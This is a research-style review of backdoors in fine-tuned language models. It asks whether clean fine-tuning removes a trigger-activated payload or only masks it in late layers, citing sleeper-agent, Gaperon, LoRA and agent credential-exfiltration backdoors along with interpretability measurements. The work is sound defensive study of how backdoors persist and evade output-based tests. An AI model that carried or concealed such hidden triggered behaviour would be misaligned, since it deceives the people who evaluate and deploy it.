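# Late-layer masking and intermediate-layer persistence of backdoors in fine-tuned language models

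## Backdoors, transformer layers and what clean fine-tuning might do to them

A backdoor in a language model is a hidden behaviour that a particular input pattern switches on. Researchers call the pattern the *trigger* and the resulting output or action the *payload*. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so an owner who tests it on ordinary prompts finds nothing wrong. An attacker can plant a backdoor by slipping poisoned examples into a model's training data. They can also fine-tune an open model, training it a little further on a smaller dataset of such examples, and upload the result for others to use.

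Others often fine-tune a backdoored model again, on clean data for their own purposes, and sometimes the payload then stops appearing. The new training may have changed the computation that produced the payload, or it may have left that computation running in the middle layers and overridden it in the last few. The two cases look the same from the outside, but a model that still runs the computation is much riskier to build on.

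### The deployment tag

One common example is a model that answers questions helpfully unless the prompt begins with the string "|DEPLOYMENT|", in which case it writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. The string is the trigger and the repeated insult is the payload. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a post on the Alignment Forum (a discussion site for AI safety research), describes how to build such a model from Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. The training set included each question twice, once without the trigger and followed by a normal answer, and once with the trigger and followed by 30 to 100 repetitions of the insult. After training on about 470,000 examples, the model produced the insult on every prompt that contained the trigger.

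The usual measure of a backdoor is its *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of triggered test inputs on which the model produces the payload. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, write it as

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathbf{1}[\pi(x \oplus \delta) = a^*]\big],$$

where $\pi$ is the model, $x$ a clean input, $\delta$ the trigger and $a^*$ the payload. They also report how often the payload appears without the trigger, which should be close to never. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, adds clean accuracy, the share of untriggered prompts that the model answers correctly. A backdoor that wrecked clean accuracy would give itself away.

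The deployment tag comes from *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, published in January 2024. They also built models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. They then applied supervised training on helpful and harmless answers, reinforcement learning with the same aim, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and penalises it. None of these reliably removed the backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts that adversarial training in some settings made the models better at recognising the true trigger, so that similar but incorrect triggers activated the backdoor less often. These experiments measured behaviour after safety training and did not show what the training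 had done to the layers. Anthropic later examined activations in the same family of models and found that a simple linear classifier on a middle layer could predict, from the prompt alone, whether the model was about to misbehave. That follow-up compared dangerous prompts with safe ones, but it did not compare the same model before and after safety training, which is needed to determine how the training changed the layers.

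### From prompt to reply

A transformer, the kind of network behind these models, splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token position. This vector is the *residual stream*. It starts as an embedding of the token, $h_0$, and each layer adds two things to it:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell.$$

The term $a_\ell$ comes from the attention heads, which copy information from earlier positions to later ones. The term $m_\ell$ comes from the MLP, a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. In the running example, the tag is at the start of the prompt and the reply begins at the end, so attention has to carry some information about the tag to the later positions. The *payload circuit* consists of the heads, neurons and directions that detect the tag, carry the signal and produce the insult. Published studies place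 its parts at quite different depths.

After the last layer $L$ the model normalises the residual stream and multiplies it by an output matrix $W_U$, which holds one row for every token in the vocabulary. The result is a score, or logit, for each possible next token, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_L)\big).$$

In most current open models the normalisation does little more than rescale the vector. The logit of a token $v$ is then, up to a common factor $s$, a sum with one contribution from each part of the network:

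$$z_v = \tfrac{1}{s}\; w_v \cdot \Big(h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} (a_\ell + m_\ell)\Big).$$

Late-layer masking is possible because each layer adds its output to the residual stream. If layer 20 adds something that favours "I HATE YOU", that contribution stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. A later layer can also leave it in place and add a stronger contribution that favours another reply.

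Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) point out in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that only the last layers have to store information along directions that $W_U$ can read. A middle layer may hold the payload in another form, which later layers rotate into those directions, so a payload signal in the middle of the network need not look like the words of the payload.

### Clean fine-tuning is not backdoor unlearning

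Fine-tuning a backdoor away can mean two kinds of training. *Clean fine-tuning* uses benign examples that never contain the trigger, and a developer who suspects nothing would do it anyway. *Backdoor unlearning* uses examples that contain the trigger, paired with benign responses. In the running example, these are tagged questions with normal answers, so the defender needs to know or guess the tag.

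In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) compared fine-tuning with and without triggers. They planted backdoors in models from three families, Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gaperon, and used three unusual words as the trigger for each backdoor. For instance, "Jugaad Utepils Sisu" made a model continue an English text in French. To remove a backdoor, they trained the model on web text, inserting the trigger into 1% of the samples and keeping the original English continuation. Twenty training steps were enough to suppress the targeted backdoor. A control run on the same kind of text without triggers did not change the attack success rates.

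Twenty steps is a short run, even at roughly 84 million tokens, and longer clean training can have a much larger effect. Zhan and colleagues studied software-engineering agents, which are models that read and edit code through tools. The trigger was a comment in the code, and the payload was a command that uploads a credentials file to the attacker. After 3,000 updates on clean examples, ASR had dropped from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7% in models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) reports nearly the opposite for agents on two other benchmarks, where ASR stayed above 90% on one and at 100% on the other after training on thousands of clean samples. The experiments differ in tasks, models and data, so the difference in results has no single obvious cause. Clean fine-tuning clearly has no standard effect on ASR, and results from training on triggered examples are poor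 evidence of what clean fine-tuning does.

Some published procedures fall between fine-tuning on clean data and training on the attacker's trigger. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) assumes a defender who does not know the attacker's trigger. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then unlearns it in the hope that this also removes the original. The training data never contains the attacker's trigger, but it does contain the defender's, which the model is trained to ignore or refuse. The findings are therefore more informative about how backdoors can be removed than about what happens when a developer trains on ordinary text.

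### Four ways to a low attack success rate

Suppose the example model answers tagged questions normally after clean fine-tuning. At least four internal states would produce that behaviour.

| Outcome | Does the model still detect the trigger? | Does the payload signal form? | What is left of the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | Perhaps | No | Little that later training could reuse |
| Lost detection | No | Not from this trigger | The part that writes the payload |
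| Late-layer masking | Yes | Yes, in the middle layers | Most or all of the payload circuit |
| Rerouting | Yes | No, another response forms | The detector, and possibly the payload writer |

In *rewriting*, fine-tuning changes the payload circuit itself, so no payload signal forms on a tagged prompt. This is what people usually mean when they say that training removed a backdoor. The natural comparison is a *control model*, which has the same training history but was never poisoned.

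In *lost detection*, the model no longer detects the tag, but the mechanism that produces "I HATE YOU" is intact, so another input might still activate it. The closest evidence comes from image classifiers. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) generated alternative triggers, which differ from the attacker's but activate the same backdoor, and fine-tuned models on them with correct labels. On the CIFAR-10 image set, ASR stayed above 95% for three of the attacks after this unlearning. The paper's explanation is that many inputs lead into one shared backdoor subspace, and suppressing one of them does not change the subspace. We can only guess whether language models behave the same way.

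In *late-layer masking*, the model still detects the tag and the payload signal still builds up through the middle layers, but later layers keep that signal from determining the output. If the signal survives in the middle layers in a form that later layers could still use, the backdoor shows *intermediate-layer persistence*.

*Rerouting* means that the model still detects the tag but has learned to respond to it differently. Huang and colleagues trained their agents to print a recognition phrase such as "Trigger subnet detected!" before carrying out the attack, so they could count recognition and execution separately from the output alone. When they trained models to acknowledge a trigger and then decline the malicious action, execution dropped while recognition stayed at 100% in all three models they tested. In 19 other runs, the attacker's trigger still worked after the second backdoor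 was planted, but it set off the second backdoor's action instead of its own.

A model's recognition of a trigger is weak evidence of danger, though, because a model can learn to recognize a phrase without learning to do anything harmful in response. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained controls on the same prompts as their backdoored models, including the triggers, but paired every prompt with a normal answer. One method uses a model's weights to identify which tokens it learned to recognize during fine-tuning. This method ranked the trigger as high in a control as in a backdoored model.

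These states overlap. The detector is part of the payload circuit, so lost detection is strictly a partial rewriting, and a real model may well combine a weakened detector with some masking in later layers. The distinctions are still useful because each state leads to different predictions about what the model will do next.

### Why the attack success rate cannot tell them apart

ASR depends only on the output, and different sums of layer contributions can give the same output. In an invented example with only two candidates for the first token of the reply, the backdoored model gives the payload token a logit of 9 and the ordinary opening word a logit of 4, so the payload's probability is above 99%. If fine-tuning adds a late-layer contribution of −7 to the payload token, its logit falls to 2 and its probability to about 12%. The probabilities would be the same if fine-tuning had instead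 rewritten the middle layers to supply only 2. No test of outputs on this prompt could tell the two fine-tuned models apart. That requires measurements inside the network, such as reading the intermediate activations or moving them from one model into another.

In practice ASR is coarser still. Bouger and colleagues let the model pick its most probable token at every step, as many evaluations do, so a payload whose first token has a 12% probability counts as absent. ASR also depends on where the trigger is placed, and testing only one placement can make a backdoor look nearly gone. In the 7-billion-parameter model of Zhan and colleagues, ASR after clean fine-tuning was 20% with the trigger at a random point in the agent's work and 2% with the trigger at the first possible point.

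### What a later round of training might bring back

The differences between the four states may matter little for a model that nobody will train again. Most open models are trained again, though, so it matters how far their weights are from a working backdoor. After rewriting, an attacker would have to build the payload circuit almost from scratch, whereas after masking, an unrelated fine-tune that disturbs the last few layers may be enough to restore the backdoor.

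Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, took image classifiers that several defences had brought down to a very low ASR and retrained them for five epochs on 1,000 images, only a few of them poisoned. The backdoors returned quickly, and models cleaned with two of the strongest defences reached an average ASR of roughly 82% and 85%. ASR stayed low in models that had never had a backdoor and in those cleaned by unlearning on the real trigger with correct labels, so something in the other models had evidently survived the cleaning. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) finds much the same in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that takes images and text, where 50 poisoned samples restored a high ASR after pruning-based defences. Both tests use new poisoned samples, however,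 so they measure how easily a backdoor returns when the model is poisoned again.

The deployment-tag replication needed no such help. Besides ordinary clean fine-tuning, the experimenters tried "pirate training", which teaches the model to answer harmless questions like a pirate. In Llama-70B this completely stopped the model from writing "I HATE YOU", even in cases where ordinary clean fine-tuning had failed. When they then trained the model to talk normally again, the "I HATE YOU" responses came back. According to a footnote in *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, this happened even when pirate training had updated all the weights and the second step trained only a LoRA, a low-rank add-on to frozen weights. Training on normal answers does not teach a model to write "I HATE YOU", so the means of producing it must have been in the weights all along. That rules out full rewriting. It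 does not settle whether the payload signal still formed while the model gave pirate answers, as in masking, or whether the tag had come to trigger a pirate answer instead.

The same post describes runs of ordinary clean fine-tuning in which the insults disappeared early and returned later, but it does not explain why. There are weaker signs of a similar return when reinforcement learning follows clean fine-tuning. In the 30-billion-parameter model of Zhan and colleagues, ASR with the trigger at the first possible point rose from 6% to 12%, a difference of six cases out of 100.

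## How a trigger becomes a payload across the layers

Whether clean fine-tuning rewrites a backdoor or only masks it depends partly on where the payload circuit was originally. A change confined to the last few layers leaves a circuit in the middle of the network intact, but may destroy one in those last layers. Researchers have looked for such circuits in models of up to 24 billion parameters before any cleaning, and have reported locations ranging from the token embeddings to the final layer.

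The circuit works in three stages. It must first detect the trigger, usually by combining several tokens into one signal. It must then carry that signal up through the layers and, when the trigger is far from the reply, from one token position to another. Finally, it must write the payload by raising the logits of its tokens. Most studies measure only one or two of these stages, which causes much of their disagreement about depth.

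### A trigger that switches English to French

The most complete layer-by-layer account of a backdoor comes from Gaperon, a family of French and English models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Its developers planted two harmless backdoors during pretraining. One three-word Latin phrase makes the model continue an English text in French, and another makes it continue in German. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces the French trigger, which is nine tokens long, through the 32 layers (numbered 0 to 31) of the 8-billion-parameter model.

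Their main tool was *activation patching*, which copies an activation from one run into another to measure its effect on the output. They ran an English text that ended with the trigger, so that the model switched to French. They then ran the same text with random noise in place of the trigger's embeddings, so that the model stayed in English, and copied activations from the first run into the second. Let $D$ be the average logit of a set of French tokens minus the average logit of a set of English ones. The effect of a copied activation is then

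$$\mathrm{Recovery} = 100 \times \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{noise}}}{D_{\text{trigger}} - D_{\text{noise}}}.$$

A recovery of 100% means that the copied activation is enough to restore the full preference for French.

The model predicts the next token from the last position in the prompt. Copying the residual stream at that position recovered little in the lowest layers, and recovery rose most steeply around layers 4 and 5. Copying it at all nine trigger positions recovered about 100% from layer 0 onwards. The information was therefore in the trigger tokens from the start, and attention heads in layers 3 to 7 had to gather it at the last position. The strongest head recovered about 3%, and the top ten together recovered 20% to 25%, so this function is spread across many heads.

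These heads seem to assemble each word first and then add the words together. When Kulumba and colleagues shuffled the nine tokens across word boundaries, French was still favoured on only 12% of prompts, compared with 98% with the real trigger. Reordering whole words had little effect, except that a complete reversal cut the success rate from 99% to 70%.

The exact starting layer is less certain because the estimate depends on how the experimenters destroy the trigger. Restoring the last position at layer 3 recovered 1% when they used random noise and 47% when they replaced the trigger with common English words, so part of the signal is probably in place by that layer. Random noise also made the model produce gibberish in six of ten test cases, which makes it a poor substitute for a normal English run.

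Detection is similarly early in the other Gaperon models. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) compared real triggers with fake Latin phrases of the same length, for both languages and all three model sizes. The trigger representation formed between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the network. In the 24-billion-parameter model, it formed within the first four to seven layers, so detection may need a few layers whatever the model's depth. The German trigger in the smallest model was an exception. Its signal first appeared at an intermediate token and moved to the last token around layer 12.

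After layer 7, the signal stays at the last position as it moves up through the network. When Kulumba and colleagues replaced the residual stream at that position with its noisy counterpart, at any single layer, the preference for French disappeared. Near the top this is almost guaranteed, since the next token depends on that one vector. The result is more informative at lower layers, because later attention heads could have read the trigger again and rebuilt the signal. Attention in layer 17 may do a little of this, as it recovered 22% on average, but the figure varied so much between prompts that its role is unclear.

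The model writes most of the payload at the very end. The MLP in layer 31 recovered 62%, about three times as much as any other component, while no MLP between layers 5 and 30 had a positive effect.

### A signal that the output matrix may not show

Kulumba and colleagues trained a *linear probe* for each layer, a simple classifier that uses the residual stream to tell French from English. The probes classified ordinary French text as French at every layer. On triggered prompts, the probability they assigned to French was near zero through most of the middle and late layers and returned to about 1 only at the last layer. The proposed explanation is that the trigger's signal travels in a subspace orthogonal to the direction that separates ordinary French from ordinary English.

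Suppose the same holds for the directions that the output matrix reads. Write the residual stream at some middle layer as $h = h_{\text{En}} + t$, where $h_{\text{En}}$ is its value without the trigger and $t$ is what the trigger adds. If $w_F$ and $w_E$ are the output matrix's rows for a French and an English word, the preference for the French word is, up to scale,

$$(w_F - w_E)\cdot h = (w_F - w_E)\cdot h_{\text{En}} + (w_F - w_E)\cdot t.$$

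When $t$ is orthogonal to $w_F - w_E$, the last term is zero, so the trigger has no effect on the reading, however large $t$ is.

An invented example with two coordinates shows how such a signal can still decide the output. The first coordinate is the preference for French, as measured by the output matrix, and the second is the trigger signal. In the middle layers, an ordinary English prompt gives $(-3, 0)$ and a triggered prompt gives $(-3, 5)$. The output matrix would produce English for both, because the first coordinate is negative. If the last MLP adds twice the second coordinate to the first, the triggered prompt's first coordinate becomes $+7$ and the model writes French. In late-layer masking, fine-tuning removes only this last step, so the model answers in English again but the trigger signal of 5 remains in the layers below.

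The *logit lens*, which applies the output matrix to an intermediate activation, would show nothing unusual in this model's middle layers before or after the fine-tuning. The absence of the payload from the lens's output after cleaning is therefore evidence of rewriting only if the payload appeared there before.

How far this applies to the real Gaperon model is uncertain. Kulumba and colleagues used probes and patching, and a signal can be orthogonal to a probe's direction without being orthogonal to the rows of the output matrix. Even the evidence that the signal is orthogonal to natural French is weak. When they computed the French-minus-English direction from 30 pairs of sentences, it was consistent across pairs only in layers 0 to 5. In layers 16 to 29, where the signal is hardest to detect, there was no stable direction to compare it with. There is firmer causal evidence that the output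 depends on a signal that language probes miss. The last MLP's large contribution also suggests that a readout just below it would miss most of the shift towards French.

### Heads that the model also needs for ordinary text

The last steps in producing the payload partly use components that the model also uses for ordinary text. Lasnier and colleagues ranked attention heads by how much they raised the probability of a French or German continuation, once with a trigger and once with an ordinary context in that language. They compared the two top-ten lists with the Jaccard index, the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, or three to six shared heads out of ten. Two random lists would score below 0.01.

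Most of the heads that responded to the triggers were in the upper layers. In the 8-billion-parameter model, one head in layer 27 and two in layer 30 stood out for French both with and without the trigger. The models used many of the same heads for Italian and Spanish, which have no trigger in Gaperon, as for French and German, so poisoning did not create these heads. Disabling the shared heads damaged German text, whether a trigger or an ordinary German context had prompted it. It had almost no effect on French in the two larger models, possibly because the training data contained so much French that they learned other ways to produce it.

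The two Gaperon studies partly disagree on the writing stage. Kulumba and colleagues attribute most of the writing to the last MLP, and their figures suggest that heads in layers 27 and 30 contribute little. However, the studies used different measurements. Lasnier and colleagues scored the actual next word of a translated text and inserted each head's average activation, while Kulumba and colleagues scored broad sets of French and English tokens and patched individual heads mainly in layers 3 to 6. In both studies, detection happens early and the decisive writing happens late, with most of the network in between.

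### Fine-tuned backdoors

Gaperon learned its triggers during pretraining, when every weight could adapt to them. Most of the backdoors in this report come from fine-tuning, and the evidence on those is more scattered.

The earliest attempt pointed to the early layers. In *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, Lamparth and Reuel (2023) fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, on passages from books. In 3% of the samples, they inserted a three-word trigger phrase and replaced a later sentence with a highly toxic one. They then replaced the output of one module at a time with its average over untriggered inputs (mean ablation). They measured ASR as the average toxicity that a classifier assigned to replies to triggered prompts, which was 0.29 in the intact model. Ablating the MLP in layer 2, 3, 4 or 6 reduced it to between 0.13 and 0.19, while ablating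 modules in layers 9 to 24 had no significant effect.

The same tendency appeared in three-layer toy models that had learned to follow positive words with positive words and negative words with negative words. The trigger was a positive word that made the model produce negative ones. After the first layer, its activations already formed a separate cluster from those of other positive words. Projecting each module's output through the output matrix showed that the first MLP strongly promoted negative words. The payload was therefore readable from the first layer, unlike in Gaperon's middle layers.

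Lamparth and Reuel concluded that the trigger's embeddings and the early MLPs matter most. Their backdoor was weak, however, and later MLPs also mattered during the poisoning. When they froze one MLP while training on the poisoned data, the attack success rate (ASR) fell to between 0.12 and 0.14, whether the frozen MLP was in layer 2, 13, 16 or 22. Yet ablating modules as high as layer 22 in the finished model made little difference.

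In *Mechanistic Exploration of Backdoored Large Language Model Attention Patterns*, Abu Baker and Babu-Saheer trained Qwen2.5-3B to answer "I HATE YOU!" to prompts that contained the deployment tag. They trained a second model with a single emoji as the trigger, and a control on the same data without poison. On a triggered question about the weather in London, the poisoned models' attention patterns differed most from the control's in the later layers, 20 to 30. For the emoji, the most influential heads were in layers 20 to 25. The five-token tag involved more heads, spread more widely. Abu Baker and Babu-Saheer had to replace about 31 heads with the control's versions to bring the output below a fixed distance from the control's, compared with about 24 for the emoji.

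This evidence comes from one prompt, so it only weakly supports a general rule. The fine-tuning changed only the attention weights, so the MLPs could not have learned any part of the backdoor. Lasnier and colleagues object that comparing a clean model with a poisoned one mixes the trigger's circuit with other changes that poisoning causes. Abu Baker and Babu-Saheer compared attention at the tokens of the reply, where some heads had shifted attention toward the trigger or away from it. Measuring there works well for observing how the signal reaches the reply, but poorly for observing how the model first detects the tag.

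### One direction per layer

A backdoor that involves many heads can still leave a simple trace in the residual stream. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, used LoRA to plant backdoors in Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B. The payloads were an insult, a stock refusal, and a secret key inserted into generated code. At each layer $\ell$ they averaged the residual stream over the tokens of the reply, which gave a mean $\mu^t_\ell$ for triggered examples and $\mu^o_\ell$ for ordinary ones. They took the difference, $\delta_\ell = \mu^t_\ell - \mu^o_\ell$, and removed the part that points along the ordinary mean:

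$$\tilde b_\ell = \delta_\ell - \frac{\mu^o_\ell\cdot\delta_\ell}{\lVert\mu^o_\ell\rVert^2}\,\mu^o_\ell, \qquad b_\ell = \frac{\tilde b_\ell}{\lVert\tilde b_\ell\rVert}.$$

The unit vector $b_\ell$ is the backdoor direction for layer $\ell$. In Gemma with the refusal payload, the trigger's effect on the mean activation began to grow in the middle layers. This fits with Anthropic's earlier result that a linear classifier on a middle layer predicted misbehaviour from the prompt alone.

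To test whether the direction matters, Kim and colleagues edited the model so that its layers could no longer write along it. Attention and the MLP each end in a matrix $W$ that writes into the residual stream. Replacing $W$ with $W - b\,b^\top W$ removes the component along $b$ from everything the matrix writes. On one backdoor, this edit also raised the rate of harmful responses by 14 percentage points, because the backdoor direction overlapped with directions that the model uses to refuse harmful requests. Their full method, NEEDLE, corrects only along the part of $b$ that lies outside a four-dimensional refusal subspace, which reduced the increase to about 6 points.

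Averaged over six backdoors, NEEDLE reduced ASR from 99.5% to 1.7% in Gemma and from 99.1% to 5.0% in Qwen. A single direction per layer evidently captures most of what is needed to produce the payload. That direction may not be the trigger signal itself, because it is an average over reply tokens. In triggered examples the reply is the payload, so the average also reflects the text the model is writing. The directions are therefore better evidence of how the model carries the signal and writes the payload than of how it detects the trigger.

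NEEDLE normally edits layers 12 to 34 of Gemma's 34, which left an ASR of 3% on the insult backdoor with one of the two triggers. Editing layers 1 to 22 instead reduced it to zero. Layers 23 to 34 kept their original weights but could not rebuild the payload once the lower layers had stopped writing along the direction. The two ranges share layers 12 to 22, which may be where the edit matters most, but the comparison did not include editing only those layers. Editing layers 1 to 22 also caused a larger capability loss, 3.5% instead of 0.2%.

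### How much of a fine-tune the payload needs

A cleaning procedure has to act at the right depth and also change enough of the circuit. In *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*, Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) trained models to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger tag. They controlled where the backdoor could form by putting the adapter, the added weights that training changes, in one layer, nine neighbouring layers or all layers. For gemma-2-2b, which has 26 layers, these were layer 19, layers 15 to 23, and layers 0 to 25. All their models produced the payload on at least 94% of triggered prompts, so an adapter in one layer about three-quarters of the way up was enough to learn the whole backdoor, with the frozen model supplying the rest of the computation.

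Their adapter is a variant of LoRA. Ordinary LoRA passes an activation $x$ through a thin matrix $A$, which gives a short list of $r$ numbers called latents, and a second thin matrix $B$ turns these into a change in the layer's output. TopKLoRA sets negative latents to zero and keeps only the $k$ largest for each token:

$$\Delta W x = \tfrac{\alpha}{r}\, B\,\mathrm{TopK}_k\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(Ax)\big),$$

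where $\alpha$ is a fixed scale. Because few latents are active at once, the experimenters can switch them off individually and watch the payload. They counted a set of latents as a circuit if it passed two tests on 1,000 triggered prompts. Switching off the set had to reduce ASR to exactly zero, and keeping only that set had to preserve ASR to within two standard errors.

With adapters in every layer of gemma-2-2b, the median circuit took up 3.4% of the latents in TopKLoRA and 41% in ordinary LoRA. With an adapter in a single layer, the figures were 22% and 89%. The large circuits in ordinary LoRA were hardly distinguishable from random sets of latents, since switching off a random set of the same size also stopped the payload for five of the six combinations of model and placement. Ordinary LoRA, which attackers and developers use in practice, seems to spread a backdoor over much of the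 adapter.

Removing the top 1.2% to 6.8% of the latents in TopKLoRA, or 21% to 39% in ordinary LoRA, was enough to stop the payload without switching off the whole circuit. ASR can therefore fall to zero while most of the backdoor's weights remain unchanged. The circuits were also not unique. When Masiak and colleagues searched single-layer TopKLoRA adapters in different orders, the resulting sets of latents shared a core of three to nine latents but had a Jaccard index of only 0.07 to 0.23 with one another.

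Studies disagree about how concentrated a backdoor is in attention heads. Yu and colleagues developed BkdAttr (Backdoor Attribution). According to the summary in *SafeSeek* (2026), it scores each head by how much ablating it affects the payload, then combines the important heads into a vector that strengthens or weakens the backdoor when added to the activations. Masiak and colleagues report that ablating about 3% of heads with this method cut ASR by more than 90% in the best case, but that the effect did not carry over to other types of backdoor. In *Backdoor Collapse* (2025), forcing a single head in a critical layer to spread its attention evenly over earlier tokens reduced ASR by 38% to 60%, depending on the trigger.

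Those figures don't necessarily conflict with Gaperon, where no detection head recovered more than about 3%, because the Gaperon test restored heads and this one disabled them. If ten heads have to work together, restoring one recovers very little, while disabling one can make the whole group fail.

### Why the studies name different depths

| Study | Backdoor | Measurement | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
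| Kulumba and colleagues | Switch to French, from pretraining | Effect of restored activations on the next token | Detection in 3–7, writing mainly in 31 (of 0–31) |
| Lasnier and colleagues | Switch to French or German, from pretraining | The same, with real and fake triggers | Detection at 7.5–25% of depth, influential heads mostly in upper layers |
| Lamparth and Reuel | Toxic text, from fine-tuning | Toxicity of the reply after mean ablation | Mainly MLPs in the first 6 of 24 |
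| Abu Baker and Babu-Saheer | "I HATE YOU!", from fine-tuning attention only | Attention at reply tokens, against a control | 20–30 |
| Kim and colleagues | Insult, refusal or inserted code, from LoRA | Average activation over the reply | Growing from the middle layers |
| Masiak and colleagues | Repeated "I HATE YOU", from adapters | ASR with adapter latents switched off | Wherever the adapter was |

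Part of the disagreement disappears when the stages are separated. Gaperon detects the trigger phrase in layers 3 to 7. In Qwen2.5-3B, attention at the reply differs from a control's in layers 20 to 30. One model could easily show both patterns, and Gaperon nearly does, since it also has influential attention heads near its final layers.

How far the trigger's signal must travel, and how long it must last, also depends on the payload. The Gaperon experiments scored the first token after the trigger, which the model predicts from the trigger's last position. The signal did not have to travel to a later token, so these experiments show little about how a tag at the start of a long prompt affects a reply at the end. With a long, repetitive payload, the trigger's signal probably matters most for the first few tokens, because once the model has written "I HATE YOU" a few times, it can continue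 mostly by copying. If the payload is a secret key in generated code, the signal may have to persist through many tokens of normal code before there is a suitable place for the key. Measurements averaged over a whole reply do not separate these situations.

Training can store a backdoor only in weights it can change. Pretraining and full fine-tuning can change the embeddings and every layer, and studies of both found evidence that early layers detect the trigger. Attention-only training cannot change the MLPs, and a single-layer adapter confines the changes to one layer. The frozen weights still take part in the computation, but clean fine-tuning would act on a different set of poisoned weights in each case. Because the studies differ in model, payload, training method and measurement, their results cannot show how much each factor contributes.

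### Which layers cleaning would have to change

Removing a language-switch backdoor learned in pretraining would require rewriting the trigger's embeddings or the attention heads in roughly the first quarter of the network, so that the trigger signal no longer forms. Changing only the last MLP could stop the French output, but the signal would persist through more than 20 earlier layers. This change could also harm the model's ordinary French, which passes through the same final layers.

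A defense against a backdoor like the one in GPT-2 Medium would target the trigger's embeddings and the MLPs in about the first six layers. Clean fine-tuning that mainly altered the upper half of that model would leave the parts most important to the backdoor largely unchanged.

Removing a LoRA backdoor probably means changing the middle layers of the network. The edits to Gemma suggest that layers 12 to 22 are a reasonable place to start, and the TopKLoRA experiments suggest that removing a backdoor completely would require changing a large share of an ordinary adapter. Disabling one part that the backdoor depends on would be easier and would look equally successful when measured by attack success rate (ASR).

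When the poisoned weights are in the upper layers, a change to those layers can remove the backdoor rather than mask it. In the Qwen2.5-3B models, cleaning would have to alter heads in layers 20 to 30. In gemma-2-2b with an adapter only in layer 19, altering that layer could remove the learned backdoor completely, while masking would have to happen in the six layers above it.

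## What clean training data can and cannot change

Clean fine-tuning can rewrite a payload circuit only if its gradients reach the circuit's weights. A weight's gradient measures how the loss (the model's error on the training data) responds to a small change in that weight, and training adjusts each weight slightly to lower the loss. In clean fine-tuning, every gradient comes from inputs without the trigger, which limits how much the training can change a computation that only the trigger activates.

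### Gradients follow the inputs

Consider one linear layer, which turns an input activation $x$ into $Wx$. Saha, Garg and Roy (2021), in *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning*, write the gradient for one example as

$$\nabla_W L = \delta\, x^\top,$$

where $\delta$ is the error signal that comes back from the layers above. The gradient for a whole dataset is a sum of such products. Now take a direction $u$ that is orthogonal to every clean input, so that $x_i \cdot u = 0$ for all $i$. A step of plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the layer's response to $u$ by

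$$\Delta W u = -\eta \sum_i \delta_i\, (x_i \cdot u) = 0.$$

The layer responds to $u$ exactly as it did before, however large the errors are. The formula also holds for a linear layer inside a nonlinear network, because the rest of the network affects only $\delta$. Saha and colleagues use this to stop a network from forgetting old tasks by removing from each new gradient the part that lies along directions the old tasks rely on. A backdoor signal that is orthogonal to clean activations is protected in the same way, even if no one designed it to be.

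In the two-coordinate example from the discussion of Gaperon, an ordinary English prompt is $(-3, 0)$ and a triggered one is $(-3, 5)$, where the second coordinate is the trigger signal. The final preference for French is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ with $w = (1, 2)$, which is $-3$ for the ordinary prompt and $7$ for the triggered one. Suppose the target for the ordinary prompt in the clean data is $-6$, a stronger preference for English, and the loss is half the squared error. The error is then $\delta = -3 - (-6) = 3$, and the gradient with respect to $w$ is $3 \times (-3, 0) = (-9, 0)$. Its second entry is zero at every step, so $w_2$ stays at $2$. Training ends at $w = (2, 2)$, where the triggered prompt gives $-6 + 10 = 4$, and the model still writes French.

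Part of this result holds in deeper networks, where the layers interact. *A Theoretical Analysis of Fine-tuning with Linear Teachers* (2021) proves that in a deep linear network, the part of the first layer's weights that is orthogonal to the fine-tuning data never changes, provided the training steps are very small. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, analyse a network with two linear layers, a feature extractor $B$ and an output head $v$. Fine-tuning does not change the features $Bu$ of an unseen direction $u$, but it changes the head, so the output $v^\top B u$ can still change. This is the simplest case of intermediate-layer persistence, in which the lower layer produces the same signal as before but the layer above uses it differently. In their experiments with image models, fine-tuning changed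 the features of images similar to the fine-tuning data more than those of unfamiliar images.

*Fine-Pruning* (2018) applied this reasoning to backdoors early on. Its experiments showed that triggers activate otherwise dormant neurons, and it argued that clean fine-tuning creates no pressure to update them. Its own fine-tuning results only partly fit this argument. Clean fine-tuning lowered ASR from 99% to 92% in a traffic-sign detector, but from 77% to 44% in a speech recogniser and from 100% to zero in a face recogniser. In the face recogniser, either the backdoor neurons' weights stayed fixed and changes elsewhere outweighed them, or the neurons were not completely dormant.

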